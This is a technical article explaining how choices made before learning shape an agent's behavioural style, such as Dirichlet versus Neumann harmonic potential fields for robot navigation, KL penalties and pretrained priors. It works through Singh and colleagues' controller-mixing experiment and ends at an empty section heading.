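# How the choice of base controllers or priors shapes an agent's behavioural style

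## What behavioural style is and how choices before learning can set it

Two mobile robots can make the same trip in different styles. One keeps to the middle of the corridor and turns away whenever it nears a wall, while the other runs close and parallel to the wall until it arrives. Both reach the goal without touching anything, so counting arrivals and collisions gives them the same score. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*, by Singh, Barto and colleagues, uses two controllers that differ in roughly this way. The difference comes from the rule each controller follows at the edge of an obstacle (mathematically, a Dirichlet or a Neumann boundary condition), which a designer chooses before the robot learns anything.

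Behavioural style means the regular features of how an agent acts that are not determined by the need to succeed at its task. An agent here is anything that picks actions, such as a robot, a game character or a language model that answers requests. A robot's habit of leaving half a metre of clearance on every run is part of its style, but a one-off swerve is not.

Researchers in animation and games make a similar distinction between task and style. In *AMP*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained simulated characters on tasks such as walking to a target and punching it. A simple reward defined the task, and a collection of motion clips defined the manner of moving. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) splits the reward into a fixed task term and a style term that depends on adjustable settings. Someone specifies the style in both systems, but often nobody does. For example,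 a robot rewarded for reaching its destination but not for keeping clear of obstacles still passes them at some distance, and something other than a clearance reward must set that distance.

To make this more exact, we can treat a task as a set of acceptable policies, where a policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proposes this as one of three possible meanings of "task". If the set contains only one policy, the task determines everything the agent does and leaves no room for style, but if it contains several, something other than the task has to choose among them. The same is true when the task is to maximise a reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward may have more than one optimal policy, in which case the agent needs some way to break the tie.

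Style is therefore relative to a task. Suppose the robot's reward depends on speed as well as arrival. The quickest line around a corner passes near the inner wall, so the reward now favours a small clearance, and part of what used to be style becomes part of the task. Two people can disagree about whether a habit is style because they disagree about what the agent's task was.

For robots, the useful measures of style are clearance (the distance to the nearest obstacle), the speed at which the robot approaches an obstacle, and the route it chooses when several lead to the goal. For language models, they are how often the model refuses a request, deceives, or takes the risky option in a dilemma. All of these measure behaviour around a hazard, meaning a state or choice in which a wrong action has serious consequences. The language-model measures are harder to interpret because they depend more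 on how the task is defined. Refusing a dangerous request is a failure if the task is to answer whatever the user asks, but a success if the task includes preventing harm, so a refusal rate counts as style only once someone has specified the task.

### Policies, rewards and priors

A policy assigns a probability to every available action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for action $a$ in state $s$. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, and the actions are switching the heater on or off. The reward, a number that scores what happens, is 1 when the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise.

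Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on such a reward. At first the thermostat flips the heater on and off at random. Over many attempts the training makes the actions that led to more reward more probable, and the thermostat comes to heat a cold room and leave a warm one alone. Formally, the aim is the policy with the highest expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

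where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones. Even this toy has room for style. A thermostat that holds the room at 69°F and one that holds it at 71°F collect exactly the same reward.

Imitation learning needs no reward. A person or an existing controller supplies demonstrations, and training adjusts the policy to reproduce the demonstrated actions, which is called behavioural cloning. The policy learns the demonstrators' style along with their skill. If every human driver in the data slows down well before a crossing, a policy that copies them accurately will too, even if nobody meant to teach early braking.

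A prior is an agent's distribution over actions before a given stage of training. It may be designed by hand or derived from data. A base controller is a complete working policy that learning builds on. Textbook reinforcement learning starts from a random policy, so its prior contains little worth studying. Lambert notes that language models differ because their reinforcement learning starts from a strong pretrained model.

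### The stages of language-model training

For a language model the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Training begins with random parameters. In pretraining the model processes a huge body of text and adjusts its parameters to predict each token from those before it. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise

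$$\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

the log-probability of each actual token $x_t$ given its predecessors. This is imitation on a very large scale, with the authors of the text as demonstrators. The product, a base model, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", in Lambert's example, it might carry on with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if filling out a quiz.

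Midtraining continues the same kind of prediction on a smaller, selected body of text. Developers use it to strengthen particular abilities, and sometimes to prepare the model for later training. Everything after midtraining is called post-training, which has three common parts. Supervised fine-tuning is imitation again, this time of good answers to instructions. Preference optimisation uses comparisons between two answers to the same prompt to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. It either trains a separate reward model on the comparisons first or updates the language model on them directly, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's output, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running a unit test on code, and the result determines the reward. *What Broke & Why* (Verma,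 2026) describes these three parts as teaching form, taste and judgment, respectively.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of openly released models. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtraining 100 billion, and a further stage accustomed the models to long documents. For the larger "thinking" model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, these three stages took about 47 days and post-training about 9. The stages also overlap in content, since the midtraining text deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning similar to those used later in post-training. The same team trained another variant by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning first.

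The result of each training stage serves as the prior for the next, so "before learning" is relative to the stage. For fine-tuning, it includes the choice of pretraining text, and for the reinforcement learning that follows, it also includes the choice of fine-tuning data.

Lambert describes preference optimisation as largely a matter of style, meaning the tone and format of an answer, such as warmth or the use of lists. Behavioural style also includes conduct, such as whether a model lies to get a task done, which can differ between two models that write in the same warm tone.

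### Three routes from an early choice to a lasting style

A choice made before learning can limit which policies the learner is able to express, or penalise it for departing from its starting policy. It can also determine which behaviours the learner tries, and therefore which ones a reward can strengthen. All three mechanisms produce an agent that keeps its old habits after training, but the expected effect of more training is different for each.

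The simplest case is a limit on which policies an agent can express. A reinforcement learner searches for the best policy it can build from the available actions, so a designer can choose those actions to rule out most unacceptable policies. Singh and colleagues did this to keep a robot from crashing while it learned, and accepted that the best possible policy might be ruled out too. Suppose, as an invented example, that a base controller drives half a metre from the wall and learning can shift its path by at most ten centimetres. No reward, however large, will bring the robot closer than forty centimetres. Behaviour should therefore move to the edge of the permitted range and stay there, even if the reward is doubled, until a redesign widens the range.

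A penalty for departing from the prior discourages some behaviours without ruling any out. In language-model training this is usually a KL penalty, which grows as the trained policy's action probabilities move away from those of a reference policy and is scaled by a coefficient $\beta$. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, describe the result as a trade-off between reward and closeness to the prior, and write that the prior can serve as a "constraint, regularizer, or shaping reward". Enough reward can overcome the prior, so style should change gradually as the reward for changing it rises or as $\beta$ falls. But when two behaviours earn the same reward, even a small penalty favours whatever the prior already did. The penalty therefore matters more for style than its size suggests, because style consists mostly of choices that don't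 affect the reward.

Choices made before learning can also shape style through the experience the agent collects. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that occurred and scored well. A robot that always keeps to the middle of the corridor collects no evidence about the path along the wall, so a reward for speed cannot reinforce that path even if it is faster. Likewise, a language model that never attempts a certain kind of solution gets no reward for it. Coverage, the probability that the starting policy gives to the desired behaviour, therefore matters a good deal, as does the way the reward assigns credit. Verma lists a reward stuck at zero among the standard failures of language-model training and points to partial credit as a remedy. Unlike a sparse reward, which credits only full success, a dense reward credits progress and so can lead a policy step by step toward behaviour that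 it would almost never produce in full. How far the starting policy limits what the agent can learn depends on the randomness in the agent's choices, the number of attempts and the design of the reward.

These distinctions resemble older ones in machine learning, where "bias" means whatever leads a learner to one conclusion over another when both fit the data. Gordon and Desjardins divide biases into representational ones, which define the space a learner searches, and procedural ones, which govern the search. Limits on expression belong with the representational biases, while penalties and exploration belong with the procedural ones.

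A single choice often affects style in more than one way. Starting from a pretrained language model determines which answers the agent tries first, and if the same model is also the reference for a KL penalty, it determines how much each departure from its behaviour is penalised. Researchers have to intervene to tell these effects apart. Raising the reward for a new behaviour should have an effect if a penalty is maintaining the old style, but not if the policy cannot express the new behaviour. A larger reward will also have no effect if the agent never tries the new behaviour, but a few demonstrations may help a lot.

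### When the starting point should wash out

The null case for judging the effects of a base controller or prior is a learner that can express every behaviour, tries every behaviour, is not penalised for departing from its prior and receives different rewards for different behaviours. Where such a learner starts should not affect its final behaviour.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved a version of this. They studied policies that keep a separate score $\theta$ for each action in each state and turn the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. With only one state, a training step is

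$$\theta(a) \leftarrow \theta(a) + \eta\,\pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar r$ the average reward under the current policy. Actions that beat the average go up and the rest go down. From any starting scores, this process converges to optimal reward. The result extends to many states provided that training can begin in every one of them. If training leaves a state out altogether, its scores may never change, and whatever the starting policy did there survives. That exception matters for hazards, which are often the states an agent visits least.

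The theorem assumes exact gradients and a separate table entry for every state and action. Real systems estimate gradients from samples and use neural networks that share parameters across states, so the result is more useful as a benchmark than for predicting how those systems will behave.

Agents can also converge to the best reward and still behave differently. When several actions tie for best, the proof tracks only their combined probability. For example, an agent might choose between the middle of the corridor and the wall route, which both earn 1, and a crash, which earns 0. If the starting probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the average reward is 0.8. One step with $\eta = 1$ raises the middle route's score by 0.12 and the wall route's by 0.04, and lowers the crash's by 0.16. The middle route goes from 3 times as likely as the wall route to about 3.25 times, and the ratio keeps growing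 as long as crashing has any probability. Training removes the crashes, as it should, but it also strengthens the initial preference for the middle route, even though both routes earn the same reward.

Even where the rewards differ, training can take a long time to overcome the starting policy, because the factor $\pi(a)$ in the update makes a rare action gain probability slowly however good it is. For the single-state case, Mei and colleagues show that the remaining shortfall in reward after $t$ steps is at most proportional to $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point during training. If $c$ is ten times smaller, the bound takes a hundred times as many steps to reach the same shortfall. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (Cen and Chi, 2023) reviews a harsher result for problems with many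 states, some of which take exponential time or worse just to reduce the shortfall to a constant. If the starting policy's influence fades that slowly, it will remain after any training run that someone will pay for.

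## Potential fields: how the rule at the wall decides how a robot passes it

Singh and colleagues built both their robot controllers from potential fields. A potential field assigns a number to every position on the map, high near obstacles and lowest at the goal. The robot moves in whichever direction the number falls fastest, like a ball rolling downhill.

Oussama Khatib brought the idea to robotics in 1985. In his version, the goal attracts the robot, every obstacle repels it, and the robot follows the sum of these forces. The method is fast and easy to program, but the forces can cancel. If a wide obstacle stands directly between the robot and the goal, the robot stops in front of it, where the repulsion equals the attraction. This point is a local minimum of the potential, so moving in any direction would raise the potential, even though it is lower at the goal.

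This happens often in cluttered spaces. Frascarelli, Pallottino and Landi (2026), in *Extending Harmonic Function Methods via Root Locus for Coordinated Path Generation*, ran fifty trials on each of two maps, giving five robots random starts and goals in each trial. Khatib's potentials succeeded in 24% of the trials on one map and 6% on the other, and most failures came from local minima behind obstacles. When each robot instead followed a potential of the kind described next, all the robots reached their goals, although some paths crossed in about a quarter of the trials.

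### Potentials without local minima

Connolly, Burns and Weiss (1990), in *Path Planning Using Laplace’s Equation*, got rid of the local minima by allowing only potentials $\phi$ that satisfy

$$\frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial y^2} = 0$$

everywhere in the free space. This is Laplace's equation, and its solutions are harmonic functions. The two terms measure how the surface curves along $x$ and along $y$. At the bottom of a bowl it would curve upward in both directions, and the terms could not add up to zero. Where a harmonic function curves upward one way, it has to curve downward the other way by the same amount. The general theorem, which also covers flat spots, is the maximum principle: a harmonic function that is not constant takes its lowest and highest values only on the boundary of its region. If the goal is the only low part of the boundary,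 going downhill leads there.

Level points can still exist, but only as saddles. An obstacle typically has one nearby, where the routes to its left and right divide. A robot placed exactly on a saddle would stall, but the slightest disturbance would get it moving again. Connolly and Roderic Grupen developed the approach further in a 1993 paper on harmonic functions in robotics.

A harmonic potential has to be computed by solving Laplace's equation for the whole map at once. Adding up one term per obstacle, as Khatib did, would also give a harmonic function if each term were harmonic, but Connolly and colleagues give two reasons why this fails. First, the potential along a wall made of many point sources is finite, so a strong enough goal can overwhelm it and draw the robot through the wall. Second, the sum cannot account for how obstacles combine. Closing the left door of a maze and opening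 the right one changes the summed slope by the same amount whatever the other walls look like, even though those walls determine whether the robot should now turn left or right.

In practice, the program covers the map with a grid, where Laplace's equation requires every free cell to equal the average of its neighbours (four of them in two dimensions). It fixes the values of the obstacle and goal cells, then goes through the free cells repeatedly, replacing each value with the average of its neighbours until nothing changes. This procedure is called Gauss-Seidel relaxation. In a single row with an obstacle cell at 1, three free cells and a goal cell at 0, the free cells settle at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. For a maze on a 55 by 44 grid, Connolly and colleagues needed 639 passes and 74 seconds on a computer of the time. The program could then trace a path from any starting point in under a second,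 because the same field works for all of them.

### Two rules at the wall

Laplace's equation has many solutions on the same map. The designer picks one of them by specifying how $\phi$ behaves at the edges of the free space, and this specification is the boundary condition. A Dirichlet condition fixes the value there, usually at 1 on every wall and 0 at the goal. A Neumann condition fixes the slope across the wall, usually at zero:

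$$\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial n} = 0,$$

where $n$ is the direction perpendicular to the wall.

The slope of $\phi$ at the wall has a part along the wall and a part across it. With a Dirichlet condition, $\phi$ has the same value all along the wall, so the part along it is zero and the whole slope points across. The wall also has the highest value on the map, so a robot there moves downhill, straight away from the wall. With a zero Neumann condition, the part across the wall is zero, so any slope that remains runs along the wall and the robot moves parallel to it.

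The potential $\phi$ behaves like the voltage in a thin conducting sheet, and the robot follows the current to the goal. A Dirichlet wall is like a metal bar held at 1 volt, and current leaves it at right angles. A Neumann wall is like an insulator, and current flows along it.

Neumann walls are not enough by themselves. Insulators supply no current, so if the goal is the only place with a fixed value, $\phi = 0$ everywhere solves the equation and the robot gets no direction. *Harmonic potential functions* (LaValle, 2020) describes combining Dirichlet and Neumann conditions to make robots follow obstacle boundaries and still reach the goal. *Managing the Dynamics of a Harmonic Potential Field-Guided Robot* (Masoud, 2016) uses one such combination. It sets $\phi$ to 1 at the robot's starting point and 0 at the target, with zero slope across the walls, so the starting point supplies the current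 that the walls supply in the Dirichlet version.

### A long corridor

As an illustration, take a long straight corridor of width $w$ whose end, at $x = 0$, is the goal. Let $x$ be the distance from the goal and $y$ the distance from the nearer wall. With the walls at 1 and the goal at 0, the Dirichlet solution is

$$\phi(x,y) = 1 - \frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{n=1,3,5,\dots} \frac{1}{n}\,\sin\!\left(\frac{n\pi y}{w}\right) e^{-n\pi x/w}.$$

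The later terms die out quickly. One corridor width from the goal, the second term in the sum already contributes less than 0.2% as much slope as the first, so farther out the first is all we need:

$$\phi(x,y) \approx 1 - \frac{4}{\pi}\,\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi y}{w}\right) e^{-\pi x/w}.$$

Differentiating gives a downhill slope toward the goal that is proportional to $\sin(\pi y/w)$ and one away from the nearer wall that is proportional to $\cos(\pi y/w)$. The robot's heading, measured from the corridor's axis, is therefore

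$$90 - 180\,\frac{y}{w}\ \text{degrees}.$$

The angle is 90 degrees at the wall, so the robot drives directly away from it. The angle falls to 45 degrees a quarter of the way across and to zero in the middle.

Suppose the corridor is 2 metres wide and the robot starts 1 centimetre from a wall, far from the goal. After advancing 1 metre, it is 87 centimetres from that wall, and after 2 metres it is 97 centimetres away, almost in the middle. It keeps to the middle for the rest of the trip, however long the corridor is.

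For the Neumann version, let the corridor have length $L$ and put the value 1 at the far end. The solution is $\phi = x/L$, which has no slope across the corridor, so the robot always heads along the axis. A robot that starts 1 centimetre from the wall is still 1 centimetre from it when it arrives. In a straight corridor, Neumann walls therefore preserve the robot's starting clearance and do not attract it, while Dirichlet walls replace that clearance with one that depends on the shape of the space.

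The Neumann ramp is also equally steep everywhere, while the Dirichlet slope shrinks as $e^{-\pi x/w}$. Five widths from the goal, that factor is about 1.5 in ten million. In exact arithmetic, this would not affect a robot that uses only the direction of the slope. But computers round numbers, and almost all the values on a Dirichlet map are so close to 1 that rounding can erase the differences between them.

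In *Log-Space Harmonic Function Path Planning*, Wray, Ruiken and colleagues measured this problem on a map of a real office with about 1.7 million cells. The ordinary method produced a path to the goal from only 0.67% of the free cells. They put the rounding limit at roughly one part in $10^{7}$ for single-precision numbers and $10^{16}$ for double precision. In the corridor above, the exponential factor would reach those limits about five and twelve widths from the goal, so doubling the memory per number adds only about seven widths. Connolly and colleagues had already met the problem and used up to 80 bits per cell on some maps.

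To remedy this, Wray and colleagues propose computing, in effect, the logarithm of $1-\phi$ instead of $\phi$. Taking a logarithm changes a surface's steepness but not the direction of its slope, so the paths stay the same. In the corridor, it turns the exponential decay into a constant slope. With this change, every free cell in all seven test maps had a valid path. The Dirichlet field's weakness is therefore a numerical problem that programmers can fix without altering the robot's style.

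Reliability may have influenced which controllers people preferred. *A Comparative Study of Dirichlet and Neumann Conditions for Path Planning* (Karnik, Dasgupta and Eswaran, 2004) concluded that Neumann conditions were more reliable and faster than Dirichlet conditions. A designer who chose them for reliability would also have got a robot that runs along walls.

### What the Dirichlet path optimises

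The Dirichlet robot's preference for open space looks like caution, although the designer only set the potential's value at the walls and solved an equation. In 1994 Connolly showed that the solution can be interpreted in terms of risk.

Suppose a walker moves around the grid at random, stepping to each of the four neighbouring cells with probability 1/4, until it reaches an obstacle or the goal. Let $p$ be the probability that it reaches an obstacle first, given the cell it starts from. Then $p$ is 1 on obstacle cells and 0 at the goal. On every other cell, $p$ is the average of its values on the four neighbouring cells, because the walker is equally likely to step to each. These are the equations that relaxation solves with Dirichlet walls, and they have only one solution, so $\phi$ and $p$ are the same function. In the row of three free cells described earlier, a walker that starts beside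 the obstacle and steps left or right at random has a 75% chance of hitting it before reaching the goal.

Even in the middle of the corridor, a random walker five widths from the goal has only about one chance in five million of reaching it before touching a wall. That chance stays close to zero whichever way the walker steps, so the slope is slight and the field is weak.

Coelho, Sitaraman and Grupen, in *Parallel Optimization of Motion Controllers via Policy Iteration*, describe the harmonic controller as optimal because it "minimizes collision probabilities at every step". At each step the robot moves in the direction that reduces the collision probability fastest, but this is the probability that a walker moving at random from then on would collide. A robot that follows the field exactly never collides, and neither does one that follows the Neumann field exactly. The safety margin protects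 against random movements that a precise robot will not make.

Coelho and colleagues note that TD(0), a standard reinforcement-learning method, arrives at the same controller when an agent in a grid world is rewarded only for reaching the goal and its run ends if it hits an obstacle. TD(0) estimates how much reward an agent can expect from each state under its current behaviour. For an agent that wanders at random, the expected reward is the chance of reaching the goal first, $1 - \phi$, so climbing that value is the same as descending $\phi$. An agent can therefore learn to keep clear of walls without being rewarded for clearance.

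However, this habit depends on estimating the values under random behaviour. If the agent estimated them again while following the new controller, without errors or discounting of later rewards, every cell would be worth 1 because the agent would always arrive. The values would then no longer favour the middle of the corridor over the edge.

There is also a version of the result for a robot whose movements really are disturbed at random. Start with the random walker and keep only the runs in which it happens to reach the goal without touching a wall. Rutgers University's *The Doob-h transform* shows that these successful runs follow a random walk of their own, with altered probabilities. If $h = 1 - \phi$ is the chance of success, the probability of stepping from cell $a$ to cell $b$ becomes

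$$\check P(a,b) = P(a,b)\,\frac{h(b)}{h(a)},$$

where $P$ is the original probability. Steps toward better prospects become more likely, and steps into a wall become impossible because $h$ is zero there.

For a walker that moves continuously, the change amounts to a push in the direction in which $\log h$ rises fastest, the same direction the Dirichlet robot takes. The push grows without limit as the walker nears a wall. In the 2-metre corridor, the sideways part of the push is zero in the middle, but 1 centimetre from the wall it is about 64 times as strong as the part toward the goal.

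This push solves an optimisation problem in which a robot steers while random jolts knock it about. The penalty at every moment is half the square of the steering force, and it becomes infinite if the robot ever touches a wall. *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* (2019) connects this kind of control problem with the conditioned walk, because the steering with the lowest total penalty reproduces the successful runs. *A class of stochastic control problems with state constraints* (2026) recovers the same conditioned process as a special case of a broader family of problems, which can include other penalties during the run and at its end.

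The Dirichlet style is thus the best way to reach the goal with certainty and as little steering effort as possible under random disturbances. The designer may never have considered this objective, which ignores travel time and distance. If the robot's owner cares about speed and its motion is accurate, much of that caution is wasted. Singh and colleagues had their robot learn a mixture of the two controllers for this reason.

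Neumann walls correspond to a different walker, which bounces off them and keeps going. On the grid, a cell beside such a wall has no neighbour on that side, so the average uses the cell's own value in place of the missing one. In the corridor, $x/L$ is the probability that the bouncing walker reaches the far end before the goal. Touching a wall carries no penalty, so the field does not push a robot away from it.

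### Adding clearance to Neumann walls

A zero Neumann condition therefore guarantees only that the path does not enter the obstacle, as Frascarelli and colleagues say. It does not determine how close the path comes. They approximate the Neumann field by adding mirror images of the starts and goals inside the obstacles, then images of those images, to a chosen depth. This depth is meant to control numerical accuracy, but it also changed the clearance. In one example, the path cut into an obstacle at depth one, cleared the obstacles by 0.004 in the units of their transformed map at depth two, and cleared them by 0.025, about six times as far, at depth three.

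Their solution is to enlarge every obstacle by the robot's radius before planning, and to shrink the outer boundary by the same amount, so that the planner can treat the robot as a point. Enlarging the obstacles further adds as much clearance as the designer likes. If we thicken the walls of the 2-metre corridor by 30 centimetres on each side, no path can come within 30 centimetres of the real walls. The robot still runs parallel to them, though, and one that starts 31 centimetres away stays 31 centimetres away. Enlarging the obstacles sets a minimum distance but doesn't make the robot move to the middle, as the Dirichlet robot tends to.

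A designer who wants some of that tendency can choose a nonzero Neumann slope. Kopo, Bechlioulis and Kyriakopoulos (2023) did this in *Harmonic Field-based Provable Exploration of 3D Indoor Environments* for a simulated flying robot that explores a building. Their field slopes away from known surfaces and toward the edges of unexplored space. The slopes have to balance over the whole boundary, so strengthening the push from the walls also strengthens the pull from the unexplored regions. A separate rule slows the robot within a set distance of the boundary, using a constant unrelated to Laplace's equation to set its approach speed.

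Other designs mix the conditions on a single map. *Robotic Motion using Harmonic Functions and Finite Elements* reports that this gave smooth paths that avoided the corners of walls and obstacles, and kept the slope from becoming too small to compute with.

The choice of field also affects which side of an obstacle the robot passes. In *Customize Harmonic Potential Fields via Hybrid Optimization over Homotopic Paths*, Wang, Guo and Guo (2025) mathematically shrink each obstacle to a point and give it a positive weight. A point source has an infinite potential, so the robot cannot drive through it, although it could drive through a wall built from such sources. Changing the weights can make the robot pass on a different side and still reach the goal safely. One of their examples is a service robot that should stay out of the kitchen when it takes out the rubbish. Default weights also produce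 a particular route, which the user may not have wanted.

All of these guarantees assume that the robot can change direction instantly, which a robot with mass cannot do. Masoud simulated a 1-kilogram robot that started at rest, driven by the slope of a harmonic field and slowed by a little friction, and it hit the walls of the room. More friction brought the robot back toward the intended path but made it impractically slow. Masoud then applied friction only to motion that departed from the direction of the field. This kept the path well behaved and made the robot more than five times faster than with heavy friction in every direction.

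## Learning to mix or retune fixed controllers

The Dirichlet and Neumann fields depend only on the map. They take no account of the robot's mass or the strength of its motors, so neither is likely to give the fastest trip. Singh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to speed the robot up while keeping most of the fields' protection against crashes. Their agent doesn't choose accelerations. In each state $s$ it chooses a single number $k(s)$ between 0 and 1, and the robot follows the command

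$$[1-k(s)]\,\pi_D(s) + k(s)\,\pi_N(s),$$

where $\pi_D$ is the Dirichlet controller's command and $\pi_N$ the Neumann controller's.

A bad blend of two controllers that already reach the goal usually only delays the agent a little. The agent also has a smaller space to search, because it chooses one number instead of the two components of an acceleration.

### The experiment

The simulated robot was a point of unit mass that could accelerate in any direction, up to a fixed limit. Its state included velocity as well as position, so $k$ could depend on both, although the two fields depend only on position. A simple feedback controller turned the mixed slope into accelerations. The robot had to reach the goal region from any starting point in the least time, without touching a wall.

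The agent learned $k$ by Q-learning. This method keeps an estimate $Q(s,k)$ of the total reward that follows if the agent uses the weight $k$ in state $s$ and makes the best choices it can afterwards. After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the estimate changes by

$$Q(s,k) \leftarrow Q(s,k) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{k'} Q(s',k') - Q(s,k)\,\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far each new experience moves it. A small neural network stored the estimates.

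One map had two rooms joined by a corridor, and the other was a single horseshoe-shaped corridor. On both, the trained robot reached the goal sooner on average than either pure controller, with a larger advantage on the two-room map. On that map, the agent had learned to follow the Neumann controller in the left-hand room and the Dirichlet controller in the right-hand room when the robot was at rest. The same robot therefore tends to run along the walls in the left-hand room and keep away from them in the right-hand one. Because the objective was speed, the robot's distance from the walls in the right-hand room was a by-product of finding a fast route, and a stronger motor might have changed it.

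On the two-room map, Singh and colleagues also trained an agent that chose the accelerations directly. It needed more than 20,000 trials to match the mixing agent's performance after 100, and it crashed into the walls more than 200 times. But its final solution was 6% better.

That 6% gap is the measured effect of the restriction on one map. Neither of the two trained agents had necessarily found the best policy available to it, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. If the mixing agent had already found its best mixture, more training would not have closed the gap, and the designer would have had to supply different controllers.

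Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured similar losses in performance on other tasks. In one, a motor too weak to lift a pendulum directly had to swing it upright by adding energy over several swings. By the end of training, an agent that could only switch between two controllers that always add energy took 21.0 seconds on average. An agent that could apply full torque in either direction took 19.5 seconds, and one that also controlled the final approach itself took 18.7. The energy-adding controllers always push the way the pendulum is moving, so the restricted agent could not learn the faster strategy of sometimes pushing against the motion to turn the pendulum around sooner.

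In return, the restricted agent was far more dependable. It succeeded on every trial, and its slowest test took about 35 seconds, while both freer agents had tests that reached the 900-second limit. With a simulated robot arm, the restriction raised the final average cost from 284 to 320 but cut the cost of the worst single test from 244,510 to 2,412.

### The styles a mixture can produce

Suppose we scale the two commands to equal length in the long straight corridor. With $k = 1/2$, the robot's heading is then halfway between the Dirichlet and Neumann headings. A quarter of the way across the corridor, those headings are 45 and 0 degrees from its axis, so the mixture gives 22.5 degrees. Other weights give any angle from 0 to 45 degrees at that point, but none steers the robot toward the nearer wall.

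In the 2-metre corridor, a robot that starts 1 centimetre from a wall and keeps $k = 1/2$ is 59 centimetres from that wall after advancing 1 metre and 81 centimetres from it after 2 metres. The pure Dirichlet robot is 87 and 97 centimetres from the wall at the same points. Any constant $k$ below 1 eventually brings the robot to the middle. To hold a clearance of 50 centimetres, the agent has to use a low $k$ until the robot reaches that distance and then switch to $k = 1$.

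A robot that starts in the middle stays there under every $k$, even if moving over would give it a better line into the next bend. In the bend itself, though, the Neumann current crowds toward the inner corner, so a mixture can bring the robot closer to a wall there. The reward therefore affects the robot's style only within the range that the two controllers span.

The effect of a given $k$ also depends on how the designer scales the commands. Singh and colleagues define the commands approximately as the slopes of the two fields. If the slopes are unscaled in a corridor 20 metres long and 2 metres wide, the Dirichlet slope halfway along is more than 100,000 times smaller than the Neumann slope. With $k = 1/2$, a robot there would follow the Neumann command almost exclusively, and an agent that tried weights at random would nearly always run along the walls.

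### Does every mixture reach the goal?

Singh and colleagues argue that it does, for a robot that can change velocity instantly. At a wall, the Dirichlet command points directly away from it and the Neumann command points along it, so no mixture leads into the wall. In open space, they treat the mixed command as the slope of a surface. If the slope is never zero, the surface has no local minimum where the robot could get stuck. The slope can only be zero where the two commands point in exactly opposite directions and $k$ balances their strengths. They add that the program can check for such points, and that an exact balance is extremely unlikely in finite-precision arithmetic.

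The argument about open space has a gap. If $k$ is the same everywhere and the commands are the unscaled slopes, the mixture is the slope of $(1-k)\phi_D + k\phi_N$, which is itself a harmonic function. But the agent learns a $k$ that varies from place to place, and then there is usually no surface at all. A field of slopes must have zero curl, meaning no tendency to circulate, and the curl of the mixture is

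$$\nabla k \times (\nabla\phi_N - \nabla\phi_D).$$

This is zero only where the two slopes agree, where $k$ is locally constant, or where $k$ changes along the direction in which the slopes differ. A robot that always moves downhill on a surface cannot return to a place it has left, because it would have to be lower than when it was last there. Without such a surface, a robot might circle forever without reaching a stopping point. If $k$ is smooth and depends only on position, such a loop has to surround an obstacle, the goal or a stopping point, so endless circling is less of a risk on a map like the horseshoe than in a room full of pillars.

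A varying $k$ can also turn a stopping point into a trap, whereas the saddles of a single harmonic field never trap the robot. Suppose that behind a wide obstacle the Dirichlet field leads left and the Neumann field leads right, and that the agent learns to favour Neumann on the left side of this area and Dirichlet on the right. The robot then turns back from either side and can settle in between, as it would in one of Khatib's local minima. The commands may be very unlikely to cancel exactly at the robot's current position, but the robot can be drawn from elsewhere to a point where they do.

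Perkins and Barto describe the robot mixtures as collision-free, which is a weaker property than reaching the goal. They also warn that, in general, combining two potentials this way can lose the benefits of both.

A simple test closes the gap. Let $d = -\nabla\phi_D$ be the Dirichlet command at some point and $n$ the Neumann command. As the robot follows the mixture, its Dirichlet potential changes at the rate

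$$\frac{d\phi_D}{dt} = -d\cdot\big[(1-k)\,d + k\,n\big] = -(1-k)\,|d|^2 - k\,(d\cdot n).$$

If the angle between the commands is acute, $d\cdot n$ is positive and the potential falls. If the commands are at right angles, as they are at a wall, the potential still falls as long as $k$ is below 1. A robot whose potential is always falling can't circle, stop, or reach a wall, where the potential is highest. The only exceptions are the Dirichlet field's saddles, where $d$ is zero.

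The straight corridor passes this test because the angle there never exceeds 90 degrees, but the area behind the obstacle fails it because the commands there point in opposite directions. A designer can compute the angle everywhere before training and limit $k$ where necessary. For instance, if the commands have equal length and are 120 degrees apart, the potential falls as long as $k$ is below 2/3.

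The test doesn't depend on how the agent chooses $k$, so it covers an agent that has learned nothing yet. Perkins and Barto prove a general theorem of this kind. If every available action lowers some positive function $L$ by at least $\Delta$ until the agent reaches the goal, the agent gets there within $L/\Delta$ steps, rounded up, whichever actions it chooses. To guarantee a minimum drop for the mixing robot, the designer would have to keep $k$ a little below 1 near the walls and treat the saddles separately.

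As with the pure fields, the guarantee assumes that the robot moves exactly as commanded. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly hold when acceleration is limited, as it was for their robot, and say only that the restriction reduces the risk. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs half a metre to stop, whatever $k$ the agent picks. The only crash count they report is for the agent that chose accelerations directly.

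### Retuning the field itself

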